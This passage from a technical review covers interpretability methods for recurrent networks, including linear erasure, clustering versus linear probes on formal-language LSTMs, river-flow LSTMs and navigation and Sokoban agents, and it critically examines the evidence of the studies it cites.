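Ablating an entire unit is simpler than removing a direction spread across many units. In an LSTM without peepholes, a unit's c affects the rest of the network only through its h, so fixing h at zero throughout blocks that effect. When a direction is removed, each unit's c keeps feeding into h through tanh and a changing output gate, so the quantity can reappear in h along directions that the projection does not cover.

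Giulianelli and colleagues edited both h and c in both layers, but at only one step, and they shifted the number instead of erasing it. *Refit the Probe* deletes directions from the vector that each layer passes to the next, and describes no edit to the h and c that the LSTM passes to its next step. For parity and object order, the edit was to the LSTM's last layer. If only a normalisation step and the output layer come after that layer, as in the pretrained Mamba, the resulting loss mainly shows that the output layer reads the answer there. Any network that answers correctly must have the answer somewhere before its output, so this result reveals little about how the LSTM carries the answer from step to step.

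Newer recurrent language models pose a similar problem. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) edited Mamba and RWKV, which keep a recurrent state alongside the activations that pass from layer to layer. They computed the average difference between examples of opposite behaviours and added it to the activations, to the recurrent state or to both. Making both edits had a slightly larger effect than making one, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that changing the activations already changes the state, so the effects overlap. For the same reason, the effects of separate edits to h and c don't show how much of a quantity each vector contributes. Barez and colleagues say that interpretability research on transformers has not addressed how to trace causal effects across such state updates.

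### What linear erasure leaves behind

An LSTM can use a quantity that no linear probe finds. Suppose two entries of h, a and b, are each close to 1 or −1 at random, and the answer is "yes" when they have the same sign. A logistic regression on a and b can do no better than give every case a probability of one half, so INLP would stop before removing anything. One further step of an LSTM is enough to make the answer linear. It takes two cells with closed forget gates:

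```
c₁ = σ(10a) · tanh(10b)
c₂ = σ(−10a) · tanh(−10b)
c₁ + c₂ ≈ 1 if a and b have the same sign, −1 if they differ
```

The gates can turn a nonlinear trace into one that a weighted sum can recover, which is another reason to repeat the erasure at every step.

Trained networks can also use nonlinear codes. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. In some runs the MLP answered about 95 per cent of cases correctly from states on which a linear probe scored about 20 per cent. They argue that a linear output layer would have forced the network to encode the answer linearly. In an LSTM with a linear output layer, that argument applies to what the layer reads from h at the current step, but not to information the state holds for later steps.

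A network may hold nonlinear traces of a feature even when a linear probe reads that feature well before erasure. Jiang found that MLP probes beat linear ones by at most 0.75 points at the main layers of his Mambas and transformers, which he takes as a sign that little was hidden from the linear probes. But in the word vectors of Ravfogel and colleagues, a linear classifier recovered gender 100 per cent of the time before linear erasure, and an MLP still recovered it 85.0 per cent of the time afterward. A network that keeps its accuracy after INLP, as the small Mamba did on parity, may therefore be using a trace that the linear probes missed.

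Researchers have also tried to erase nonlinear traces. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier in INLP with a neural network and uses that network's gradient at each state to choose which direction to remove there. According to *Refit the Probe*, another approach that Ravfogel and colleagues tried in 2022 blocked one kind of nonlinear classifier but not others. So even if one nonlinear probe fails after an erasure, another may still recover the quantity, and the LSTM's own gates may too.

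## Clustering tested against linear classifiers on 1,350 networks, 2023 to 2024

Linear surrogates and clustering surrogates can miss different things, so it helps to fit both to the same states. Muškardin and colleagues did this on a large scale in a 2023 preprint to test the clustering hypothesis, which holds that a trained network's states form groups whose members share a meaning. They chose regular languages because the minimal automaton of such a language provides a correct label for every state.

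The study covers 59 languages. Five came from earlier work, including three of the Tomita languages. The other 54 came from random automata, 24 of which were Moore machines, which produce one of several outputs in each state instead of only accepting or rejecting. For each language, Muškardin and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of simple recurrent network, one using tanh and the other using ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and has no upper limit. They trained two networks of each type at each of three sizes, for a total of 1,416 networks.

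Each network trained on 50,000 random strings of up to 15 symbols. The target was perfect accuracy on a validation set for three consecutive passes through the data, because longer training might encourage clusters to form. The main analysis covers the 1,350 networks that classified at least 80 per cent of new strings correctly.

### How each state gets its true label

Muškardin and colleagues labelled each network's vector after every symbol of 2,000 validation strings with the minimal automaton's state at that point. For LSTMs, the vector included both h and c. The earlier automaton that rejects strings containing 000 has four states: A (no 0 at the end), B1 (one 0), B2 (two 0s) and D (000 has occurred). For the string 0010, the labels are:

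| Symbols read so far | none | 0 | 00 | 001 | 0010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | A | B1 | B2 | A | B1 |

The vectors after 0 and after 0010 get the same label because any continuation that is legal after one string is legal after the other. The labels therefore define a state by its legal continuations, the definition Kolen accused extraction methods of ignoring. The study tests whether grouping the vectors by nearness reproduces these labels.

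A label shows what a correct network would need to remember. A network that is right only 80 per cent of the time will sometimes be in a state that matches a different label, so some of the disagreement between clusters and labels may come from the network's mistakes.

### The ambiguity score

Ambiguity measures how far a cluster mixes different true states. If p_q is the share of cluster k that has the true label q, and |Q| is the number of automaton states, then:

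```
amb(k)  =  − Σ_q p_q log_|Q| p_q
wamb    =  Σ_k (n_k / N) amb(k)
```

The second line is the weighted ambiguity of a whole clustering, where n_k is the number of vectors in cluster k and N is the total. The logarithm has base |Q|, so the score ranges from 0, when every cluster contains only one kind of state, to 1, when every cluster contains all kinds equally.

A cluster with 90 states of one kind and 10 of another, from an automaton with four states, has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The maximum for four states is 2 bits, so the cluster's ambiguity is 0.23. This is not an error rate, since labelling the whole cluster with its most common state would be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Ambiguity also depends on the size of the automaton, and the same cluster would score 0.13 if the automaton had 12 states.

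The weighting matters when clusters differ in size. At one setting, DBSCAN, which finds dense regions of any shape, had an average ambiguity of 0.002 unweighted but 0.179 weighted. This can happen when there are many small, pure clusters and a few large, mixed ones.

Muškardin and colleagues considered a more common score, normalised mutual information, but rejected it because it can rank a mixed clustering above a pure one that has more clusters. With four equally common true states, sixteen equal, pure clusters score 0.67 on the usual version of the measure. Four equal clusters, each a 90 to 10 mixture of two states, can score 0.77, although only the pure clusters would give a correct automaton.

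### Linear classifiers and k-means

The linear classifiers were logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which assumes each label's vectors are spread around their average in the same way. In the table, n is the number of states in the minimal automaton.

| Method | Average number of groups | Mean weighted ambiguity | Networks separated perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 0.004 | 1,235 (91%) |
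| Linear discriminant analysis | 8 | 0.009 | 1,003 (74%) |
| K-means, n clusters | 8.5 | 0.395 | 49 (4%) |
| K-means, 2n clusters | 16 | 0.200 | 209 (15%) |
| K-means, 4n clusters | 33 | 0.068 | 432 (32%) |
| K-means, 8n clusters | 67 | 0.018 | 783 (58%) |

The preprint's main text gives the first two means as 0.0004 and 0.0009, but this report uses the values in the preprint's detailed table because they fit the other results better.

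A linear classifier can therefore usually recover the true states exactly, while k-means with the minimal number of clusters almost never can. Even with 8n clusters, the worst network had a weighted ambiguity of 0.67. In an automaton with eight states, a cluster whose points were split equally among four of them would have the same ambiguity.

Logistic regression has the advantage of being trained on the labels. Muškardin and colleagues also scored it on the states they had used to fit it, so it might have memorised some of them. This is unlikely to explain the result, because each network supplied about 10,000 vectors, and a linear classifier can fit random yes-or-no labels on only roughly twice as many points as it has weights. The automata had at most 72 transitions, which set the size of the networks, so the joined vector of the largest LSTM had 288 entries and the limit was about 600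 points.

K-means does better with more clusters because a network can represent one automaton state with several clusters of latent states. Muškardin and colleagues tested this on simple tanh networks whose weights they set by hand, giving each transition of the automaton its own cluster. They then added noise to the weights and retrained the networks. Of the 95 networks that reached perfect accuracy, logistic regression separated the automaton states perfectly in 92, and k-means with 6n clusters did so in 90. Training started close to a clustered solution, so these results show what clustering can do in favourable conditions, not what ordinary training produces.

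Extra clusters don't make an extracted automaton incorrect as long as each cluster is pure. A cluster and a symbol may still lead to several clusters, but these all represent the same true state, so any of them is a correct result of a majority vote. The automata that Muškardin and colleagues built from perfect clusterings had too many states, but minimisation reduced them to the correct automata.

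### Results for LSTMs

In the comparison of architectures, GRUs gave the best results with every method and ReLU networks had the highest average ambiguity, so LSTMs fell between the two. Both linear classifiers separated 88 per cent of the GRUs perfectly, and k-means with 8n clusters did so for at least three quarters. For LSTMs, the preprint plots the average weighted ambiguity of selected methods but does not give the share of networks separated perfectly. Muškardin and colleagues published code that can calculate the scores for LSTMs alone.

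Logistic regression perfectly separated at least 60 per cent of the LSTMs that met the accuracy threshold. This is the worst case, in which all 115 networks it failed to separate perfectly were LSTMs, as were all 66 networks that the threshold excluded. No such minimum can be calculated for k-means from the overall figures, because it failed on 567 networks, more than the 354 LSTMs in the study.

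Muškardin and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks cluster poorly because their values are unbounded. An LSTM's cell state c is also unbounded. When c is joined to the hidden state h, large values in c can dominate the distances that k-means measures, because k-means weights all entries equally.

Suppose an LSTM that computes parity has two active units. The first has c = 1 and h = 0.76 after an even number of 1s, and c = −1 and h = −0.76 after an odd number. The second counts the length of the string in c and keeps its output gate shut. The strings are random, with lengths from 1 to 16 equally common. K-means looks for the grouping with the smallest average squared distance between the states and their centres:

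| Number of clusters | Distance if it groups by length only | Distance if it also separates parity | Ambiguity of the better grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (n) | 6.83 | 21.25 | 1 |
| 4 (2n) | 2.83 | 5.25 | 1 |
| 8 (4n) | 1.83 | 1.25 | 0 |

With two or four clusters, k-means groups the states by length and completely mixes odd and even states. It separates odd from even only when it has enough clusters to make the length groups narrow. A linear classifier needs only one unit to separate them and can give the other a weight of zero. Rescaling every entry to the same variance would also let k-means solve this example with two clusters.

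Clusters became less ambiguous as networks learned. In the examples that Muškardin and colleagues followed through training, the rank correlation between accuracy and ambiguity was −0.96 for LSTMs, −0.9 for GRUs and −0.87 for simple recurrent networks. When networks stayed accurate on strings of 100 to 200 symbols, ambiguity stayed the same too.

### Perfect scores from tiny clusters

Mean shift was the best method when judged by ambiguity alone. It moves each centre towards the densest nearby region, and a setting called the bandwidth determines what counts as nearby. It uses no labels and does not need a preset number of clusters. At an eighth of the default bandwidth, it separated 1,331 networks perfectly, more than logistic regression did.

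This score is often uninformative. To save time, Muškardin and colleagues gave mean shift only a quarter of the vectors, or about 2,500 per network. It divided them into 391 clusters on average and 1,448 at most, and at that maximum there are fewer than two vectors per cluster. A cluster with one vector has zero ambiguity whatever its label, so a clustering that gives each vector its own cluster gets a perfect score even if the network has learned nothing. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that these clusterings often hardly group the states.

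Small clusters lower the ambiguity score even when the labels are random. With eight equally common random labels, the average ambiguity is about 0.99 for clusters of 150 vectors but 0.29 for clusters of two. Mean shift with tiny clusters is therefore like a probe that memorises a control task. Selectivity can be calculated here as the ambiguity with shuffled labels minus the ambiguity with the real labels.

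A penalty for the number of clusters is another option, and codelength, which Voita and Titov used for probes, suggests how large it should be. Sending one label for each of |K| clusters costs |K| log₂ |Q| bits. Correcting the labels in mixed clusters costs about N · wamb · log₂ |Q| bits more. Dividing the total by the cost of sending all N labels directly gives:

```
penalised score  =  wamb + |K| / N
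```

A score of 1 means that the clustering saves nothing. One cluster per vector gets exactly 1, and a single cluster that mixes all the states equally gets just over 1. For the two clusterings that normalised mutual information ranked the wrong way round, with 400 vectors in total, the penalised scores are 0.04 for the sixteen pure clusters and 0.24 for the four mixed ones. This version is a simplification, because it leaves out the cost of describing the mixture in each cluster. Applying it to the averages in the preprint gives:

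| Method | Weighted ambiguity | Clusters per vector | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, 8n clusters | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| Mean shift, a quarter of the default bandwidth | 0.011 | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Mean shift, an eighth of the default bandwidth | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.161 |

The penalty reverses the ranking, partly because mean shift had fewer vectors. If the quarter-bandwidth version had found the same number of clusters in all 10,000 vectors, it would have tied with k-means at 0.025. It would probably have found more, since a narrow bandwidth leaves more isolated vectors as the sample grows. Both methods would have to be run on equal samples to determine which is better.

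### Merging the automaton's states instead

In an earlier study, *Representing Formal Languages* (2019), Michalenko, Shah and colleagues changed the labels rather than the clusters. They trained simple recurrent networks on about 500 random regular languages and fitted classifiers to predict the state of each language's minimal automaton, which had up to 14 states. Support vector machines with curved boundaries and multi-layer perceptrons did no better than linear classifiers. But none of the classifiers was very accurate, and accuracy was lower for larger automata.

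Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks were treating some automaton states as one. They looked for such states with a greedy search:

1. Try merging each pair of labels into a "superstate".
2. Keep the merger that gives the most accurate classifier.
3. Repeat until only two labels remain.

A linear classifier usually reached 90 per cent accuracy after a few mergers. In a language of simple email addresses, the search first merged two states that both read a run of letters from a to d, one near the start of the address and one later. Michalenko and colleagues suggest that the network had learned this pattern once and used the same region of its state space wherever the pattern occurred. In a language of dates, the search mostly merged states at the same position in the string.

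Merging labels raises accuracy automatically, just as splitting clusters lowers ambiguity. With six equally common states, guessing the same label every time is right 17 per cent of the time. After five of the six are merged, always guessing the merged label is right 83 per cent of the time. Michalenko and colleagues therefore compared their search with random mergers, and the search did better. That is a weak test, since the search, unlike random merging, picks mergers for their accuracy. Running the same search on an untrained network would have been a better comparison, because it would show which mergers result from training.

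The mergers are also hard to reconcile with a network that has fully learned its language, because such a network must keep all the states of the minimal automaton distinct, as in the argument for Casey's theorem. The merged automaton accepts every string that the original accepts, and usually some others.

Imperfect learning probably explains at least part of the difference from the 2023 results. Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 training strings per language, against 50,000 in the later study, and required their networks to reach only a threshold accuracy. In their study, even a very flexible classifier mislabeled some of the states it was trained on, which suggests that some states with different labels were very close together. In the later study, logistic regression separated all the states of most networks without any mergers. A merger may therefore show that the network has not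 yet learned a distinction, rather than that it has formed a lasting abstraction.

### Context-free languages and counting

An extended version of the 2023 study, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (2024), adds context-free languages, on which the accuracy of clustering fell substantially. A likely reason is that many context-free languages require a network to keep a count with no upper limit, as the bracket-counting cell does, and a finite set of clusters cannot represent every value.

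LSTMs can learn such counts, but GRUs have more trouble. Weiss and colleagues trained ten-unit networks on two languages. The first, aⁿbⁿ, contains strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The second, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, adds an equal number of c's and is context-sensitive. The test strings included near misses, whose letter counts differed slightly.

| Network | aⁿbⁿ, accuracy | aⁿbⁿcⁿ, accuracy |
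|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 98.6% |
| GRU | 87.0% | 86.9% |

The training strings for aⁿbⁿ went up to n = 100. The LSTM handled strings correctly up to n = 256, after which small errors in its count added up and it required one b too many. The GRU accepted strings with an extra b once n exceeded 38.

A GRU has no unbounded cell state, so it must fit every count between −1 and 1. One method Weiss and colleagues describe is to divide an entry by a fixed number at each symbol. Starting from 1, division by 2 gives 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The ninth and tenth divisions give about 0.002 and 0.001, which k-means would merge. The gate must also stay at exactly one half, which is harder to learn and maintain than an extreme value.

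*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that, with finite precision, GRUs and networks with one ReLU layer are exactly as powerful as finite automata. Weiss and colleagues, however, argue that ReLU networks can count without limit. The results seem to rest on different definitions of finite precision. If every value is stored in a fixed number of bits, any network, including an LSTM, has finitely many states. An LSTM counter that adds 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gets stuck at 16,777,216. That limit rarely matters in practice, whereas the GRU in the experiment made mistakes before 40.

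Clustering is poorly suited to even a perfect LSTM counter. For aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100, the minimal automaton has 202 states: 101 for the number of a's so far, 100 for the number of b's still to come, and one for strings that have already broken the pattern. At eight clusters per state, k-means would need 1,616 clusters. A linear regression on the ten entries of c needs 11 parameters to read a count, and the same 11 would work for larger n as long as the counter stayed accurate.

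Inaccurate counters are also a problem because the same count can correspond to different values of c. The imprecise bracket counter described earlier has a value of 0.5 after 50 opening and 50 closing brackets, halfway between the values for depth 0 and depth 1. States with different labels then overlap along that entry, so neither a cluster boundary nor a linear probe on the entry can separate them.

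Some context-free languages need more than counting. With two kinds of bracket, a network must keep track of which kind to close next, and at depth d there are 2^d possible sequences of open brackets. Up to depth 10, that makes 2,047 states, so a sample of 10,000 vectors would contain about five of each on average, even if all were equally common. A probe that correctly reads the depth of such a string does not recover the order of the open brackets, which the network must also store. Weiss and colleagues also show that their simplified counter machines, which move one step per symbol, cannot recognise palindromes, another language that depends on order.

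## Probing LSTMs that predict rivers and LSTMs that act, 2018 to 2026

A river's flow depends partly on water that fell weeks or months ago and was stored in soil or snow. A network that predicts flow from weather must retain some information about that water, and hydrologists have separate estimates of how much there was. This makes river models a useful test of linear probes outside language and formal grammars.

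Frederik Kratzert and colleagues reported in 2018 that single cells of an LSTM tracked the amount of water stored as snow, although the network was trained only to predict discharge, the volume of water passing a river gauge. In 2019 they matched cells to the stores of a conventional hydrological model in two basins. Because an LSTM can also represent one store across several cells, Lees and colleagues fitted probes to the whole cell state c.

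### One probe for 669 catchments

Lees and colleagues trained a single LSTM on 669 British catchments, the areas of land that drain to a gauge. To predict one day's discharge, the network used a year of daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that the air could take up from wet ground), along with 21 fixed facts about the catchment, such as topography and soil. Its cell state had 64 entries.

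The probe's targets were the water content of four soil layers and the depth of water the snow would form if melted. Both came from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions on a 9 km grid. For each target, the researchers fitted a single elastic net, with 64 weights and one constant, across all the catchments, because they expected the network to encode a soil store the same way everywhere.

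| Target | Catchments | Median correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil water, 0–7 cm | 669 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soil water, 7–28 cm | 669 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Soil water, 28–100 cm | 669 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Soil water, 100–289 cm | 669 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Snow | 33 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The paper states that the snow probe describes 84 per cent of the variance in snow depth, but 0.84 is the correlation, so the share of variance is its square, about 71 per cent. The abstract seems to make a similar mistake, because it reports R² values above 0.8 when only one of the five correlations reaches 0.8 after squaring. Even the squared values can overstate the probes' accuracy, because a correlation ignores errors in the average level and in the size of the changes. The paper also labels its table of soil correlations as training-period scores, so they may not come from years outside the training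 data.

ERA5-Land is the output of a model, so Lees and colleagues also fitted a probe to satellite estimates of soil moisture. The median correlation was lower, at 0.64. But the satellite and ERA5-Land estimates had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so the lower score may partly reflect uncertainty about the true soil moisture.

### Average wetness and missing snow

The soil probes tracked changes over time but did not capture the difference between wet and dry catchments. In a dry catchment, the estimates varied around the national average. Lees and colleagues attribute this to the single constant, which can't suit every catchment.

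That explanation is incomplete. The probe's average estimate for a catchment is w·c̄ + b, where c̄ is the catchment's average cell state, so a linear probe can give catchments different averages if their average cell states differ. Each catchment's fixed attributes could produce such differences. Either the cell state did not encode average wetness in a form that shared weights could extract, or the penalty shrank the weights needed to extract it.

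A small neural network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units predicted the averages much more accurately. Lees and colleagues conclude that the cell state contains this information. However, the probe had about 1,500 weights and only 669 averages to learn, so it may have recognised each catchment and memorised its average. A version of Hewitt and Liang's control task could test this by giving every catchment a random average. The researchers leave another check, testing the probe on unseen catchments, to future work.

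A snow probe fitted to all 669 catchments detected nothing because all its weights were zero. Lees and colleagues explain that only 33 catchments have significant snow, defined as more than 5 per cent of precipitation falling as snow. The snow score in the table comes from a probe fitted only to those 33.

The penalty can explain the zeros even if the network tracks snow well. With the study's settings, the elastic net gives every cell a weight of zero unless at least one has a covariance above 0.15 with the target. Suppose that the target and the cells each have a variance of 1 overall, that nearly all the variation in snow comes from the 33 snowy catchments, and that the cells vary equally everywhere. The correlation across all catchments is then about 0.22 times the correlation within the snowy ones, so a cell would need a correlation of about 0.68 with snow in those 33 catchments before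 the probe could use it. If the signal is spread over many cells, they could all fall below this threshold, so a weaker penalty would have been worth trying.

### Borrowed and shifted states

Lees and colleagues ran two controls on the soil probes. In one, the probe had to predict a catchment's soil moisture from another catchment's cell state. In the other, they shifted the cell states by 180 days and refitted the probe. The ordinary probe scores in the paper's appendix differ slightly from those in the main text.

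| Soil layer | Ordinary probe | State from another catchment | State shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

They conclude that the information is specific to the catchment and the time. Scores fall when the probe uses the state from another catchment, but that state still explains roughly two thirds as much variance as the correct one. British catchments share much of their weather, so most of the information the probe recovers could be regional.

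The shifted probe can reverse the sign of a yearly cycle, so the correlation of 0.63 in the third layer may largely reflect the season. The fall in correlation from 0.90 to 0.26 in the second layer is better evidence that the state holds more than the time of year. A shift of exactly one year would be a cleaner control because it would change the weather but keep the season. For snow, the most seasonal target, the paper reports neither control.

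### What the weather alone could explain

Lees and colleagues did not report a probe on the raw weather data or on an untrained LSTM. Both baselines matter because ERA5-Land calculates soil moisture from weather data without directly using soil measurements, so the probe's target is close to a function of the same kind of data that the LSTM receives.

A simple case shows how well an untrained network might do. Suppose that a soil layer gains each day's rain and loses 3 per cent of its water per day. An untrained cell adds the same rain but keeps a fixed share f of its contents, which depends on the initial forget gate. If rain is independent from day to day, the correlation between the soil and the cell is:

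```
r = √((1 − 0.97²)(1 − f²)) / (1 − 0.97 f)
```

| Forget gate f | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with soil water | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Real soil is more complicated because its water loss depends on temperature and on how wet it already is. Still, a single untrained cell could come close to the published scores if its forget gate started near 0.9. An untrained baseline should therefore start from the same initial weights as the trained network. A baseline on raw weather should include running totals that fade at several rates, because one day's rain is a poor predictor of soil moisture.

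Lees and colleagues argue that training shaped the cell states to reduce errors in discharge, so the information in them must be useful. But Ravichander and colleagues found that encoders keep information that their task does not need. The river results show that the cell state retains enough information about past weather to reconstruct soil moisture fairly well. It is still unknown how much of this is due to training, and whether the discharge prediction depends on it.

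Soil moisture also seems to be easy to decode from different kinds of networks. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (2026) compares a model that has a designated store for surface water with black-box alternatives. The designated store tracked soil moisture at measuring stations without fitting, but a ridge probe with 101 inputs decoded soil moisture from the black-box states equally well. A good probe score therefore could not show whether a model had an explicit store.

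### Cells that conserve water

Another approach is to build a network whose cell state is an amount of water. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) argues that an LSTM's cell state can be treated as a stored quantity, such as water, only if it changes by inflow minus outflow. An ordinary LSTM doesn't meet this condition because its forget gate can remove content without counting it as outflow.

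In 2021, Hoedt and colleagues introduced a mass-conserving LSTM that does. In outline, it works as follows:

```
m_t = R_t c_{t-1} + i_t x_t       water available
h_t = o_t ∘ m_t                   water released
c_t = (1 − o_t) ∘ m_t             water kept
```

Here x is the day's precipitation. The entries of i add up to one, so all the precipitation enters the cells. R moves water between cells without changing the total. Suppose a single cell holds 10 mm of water and receives 4 mm of rain. With the output gate at 0.25, it releases 3.5 mm and keeps 10.5 mm. Water released from a "trash" cell represents evaporation and other losses, so it does not reach the river.

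The state now has a unit, but its value can still depend on the network's design. In *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron* (2024), adding a second, slower path for water to leave the soil store reduced the store's 40-year average from 549 to 269 mm. Discharge records constrain changes in storage much more than the total amount stored. If a store held an extra 100 mm that never left, a slightly smaller output gate could produce the same flow.

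Conserving mass does not guarantee realistic timing either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, built a mass-conserving convolutional LSTM called PECAN for a snowy watershed in Colorado. It has a fast and a slow store in every grid square, and they trained it only on discharge at river gauges. It predicted discharge competitively, and its cell states changed over time in a similar way to soil moisture. However, it removed snow water from storage during the winter instead of keeping it until the spring thaw.

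Wang and Gupta (2024, *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations*) recommend building networks from small conserving units that are interpretable by design. Their later paper, *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026), compares such networks with LSTMs in 513 US catchments, with a separate model trained for each catchment. The best networks of both kinds reached a median skill score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. LSTMs with one cell reached 0.81 and those with two reached about 0.88, and adding more cells brought little improvement.

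Some of the conserving units began as snow or soil stores, but training on discharge could change what they held. Wang and Gupta therefore advise against reading them as literal stores and conclude that accurate predictions do not identify a unique storage structure. This weakens Lees and colleagues' suggestion that a network trained on hundreds of catchments will learn the real physical relationships because they are the easiest solution.

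Researchers can also test a model's physical behaviour without reading its state. *HydroTuring* (2026) ran a publicly released river LSTM, not the one from the British study, through 11 tests that change the weather and check the predicted runoff. The model passed five. For example, it correctly predicted more runoff in a wetter catchment, but its predictions changed too much when the same month of weather came as hourly instead of daily records. Some of the failures may be due to the inputs, because the tests could not supply every input the model requires and the researchers derived the rest.

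### A map in the memory of a blind agent

An agent chooses actions, so a researcher can change its memory and watch what it does next. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained LSTM agents with no camera to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house. At each step, the agents received the location of the goal, their own position and heading, and their previous action. They learned from rewards in virtual copies of 483 real scenes.

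In 18 new scenes, the agents reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time. Their path efficiency was 62.9 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean always succeeding by the shortest route. They often followed walls, which they could detect only by bumping into them.

A linear probe on h and c identified collisions with 98 per cent accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent for random guessing, although always answering "no collision" would score higher if collisions are rare. A stronger argument is that a linear probe on the change in position could not identify collisions. A free step forward ends on a circle around the old position, a blocked step ends near the centre, and no straight line separates the centre from the whole circle. The LSTM must therefore have done some of the computation needed to detect collisions. An untrained LSTM might do the same, but they report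 no such comparison for collisions.

They then refitted the probe with a lasso penalty and kept the ten entries with the largest weights out of 3,072. The probe reached 96 per cent accuracy with these ten alone. A two-dimensional plot of them showed four clusters, one for collisions, one for free steps forward and two for turns. The linear probe complemented the clustering by removing thousands of entries that could have dominated the distances between states.

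The map itself required a much more flexible decoder, with almost four million weights before its convolutional layers. It used the agent's final h and c to predict which parts of the floor within 2.5 metres of the agent's path were free. Wijmans and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true free areas, which averaged 32.5 per cent for the trained agents and 12.5 per cent for an untrained LSTM that they moved along the same paths.

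The floor plan was easier to decode from the trained agent than from the untrained baseline, but the decoder supplied some of the map. After an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew another parallel to it, as in a corridor, a pattern it could have learned from other houses. The memory also held much of the agent's path. A separate decoder could estimate where the agent had been 100 steps earlier to within about 1 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when it received a state from another episode. Another useful baseline would be a map decoder that receives the path itself, because free floor near a path may be fairly predictable.

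The result did not clearly extend to agents with a depth camera. For these agents, the untrained network scored higher on overlap (42.9 against 40.1 per cent), but the trained one scored higher on an accuracy measure that weights free and blocked areas equally (61.8 against 53.1 per cent).

### Cutting and transplanting the memory

Wijmans and colleagues tested how much memory the blind agents use by rebuilding h and c at each step from only the last k observations, starting both vectors at zero. With k = 1, the agents almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000. Because the test changes both vectors in the agent itself, it is direct evidence that the agent uses information from long ago. It does not show that the information is a map, and the shortened histories may also have produced states that never occurred in training.

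After the first agent had reached its goal, they also transplanted its memory, the final h and c, into a second agent, which they placed at the original starting point and sent to the same goal. The second agent had the same architecture but had been trained separately, with memories of this kind as its initial state. Its path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first agent.

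The memory accounts for only part of this difference, which also has other causes, including the removal of episodes in which the first agent had failed. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained LSTM, scored about 72 per cent, 13 points below those with a real memory. That is still a substantial benefit, and the memory was equally useful for travelling from the goal back to the start. The second agents also took shortcuts through places that the first had not visited.

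The second agent learned to use the transplanted memory, so it is in effect another very flexible probe. It shows that an LSTM can learn to navigate with this information, but the first agent may have stored the information without using it in the same way.

### Plans in the cell state of a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced agents for such tasks that use convolutional LSTMs. The state of this kind of LSTM is a grid that matches the board, with a separate h and c for every square. Each square's gates depend on nearby squares through weights that all squares share.

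Guez and colleagues, and later Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), found that these agents play better when they have extra time to compute before acting. Planning would explain this, but so could learned shortcuts. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans in the cell state of one such agent. The agent had three layers with 32 cells per square and updated its state three times per move.

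They trained linear probes to predict two things about every square:

- Whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction it will next do so.
- Whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and in which direction the next push will go.

Each question has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The correct answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could determine them only after the episode. A probe for one square received the 32 cell-state entries at that square and had 160 weights. Bush and colleagues fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes with different levels. Because "never" is correct for most squares, they scored the probes by macro F1, which counts all five answers equally.

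The cell-state probes scored far higher than baseline probes that received the raw observation of the same square. When both kinds of probe also received the eight surrounding squares, the baseline probes improved considerably, but the cell-state probes hardly improved. This suggests that the agent stores its plan for each square in the cell state at that square.

However, the baseline is weak because a raw square shows only what is on it now, while repeated updates can carry information across the board, perhaps even in an untrained network. Two other results provide some of the missing evidence. Probes on checkpoints of the same agent improved during training, mostly early on, although the architecture stayed the same. The scores also rose when the researchers made the trained agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more updates. The board doesn't change during that time, so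 a probe that computed the plan from the board alone should not improve.

### Pushing the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. To make the agent represent a square as having answer k, they added the probe's weight vector for that answer to the cell state at the square:

```
c'(x, y) = c(x, y) + w_k
```

They designed levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short route or a longer one. Without any edit, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had gone that way. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar length. Each figure below is an average over five probes on 200 levels.

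| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
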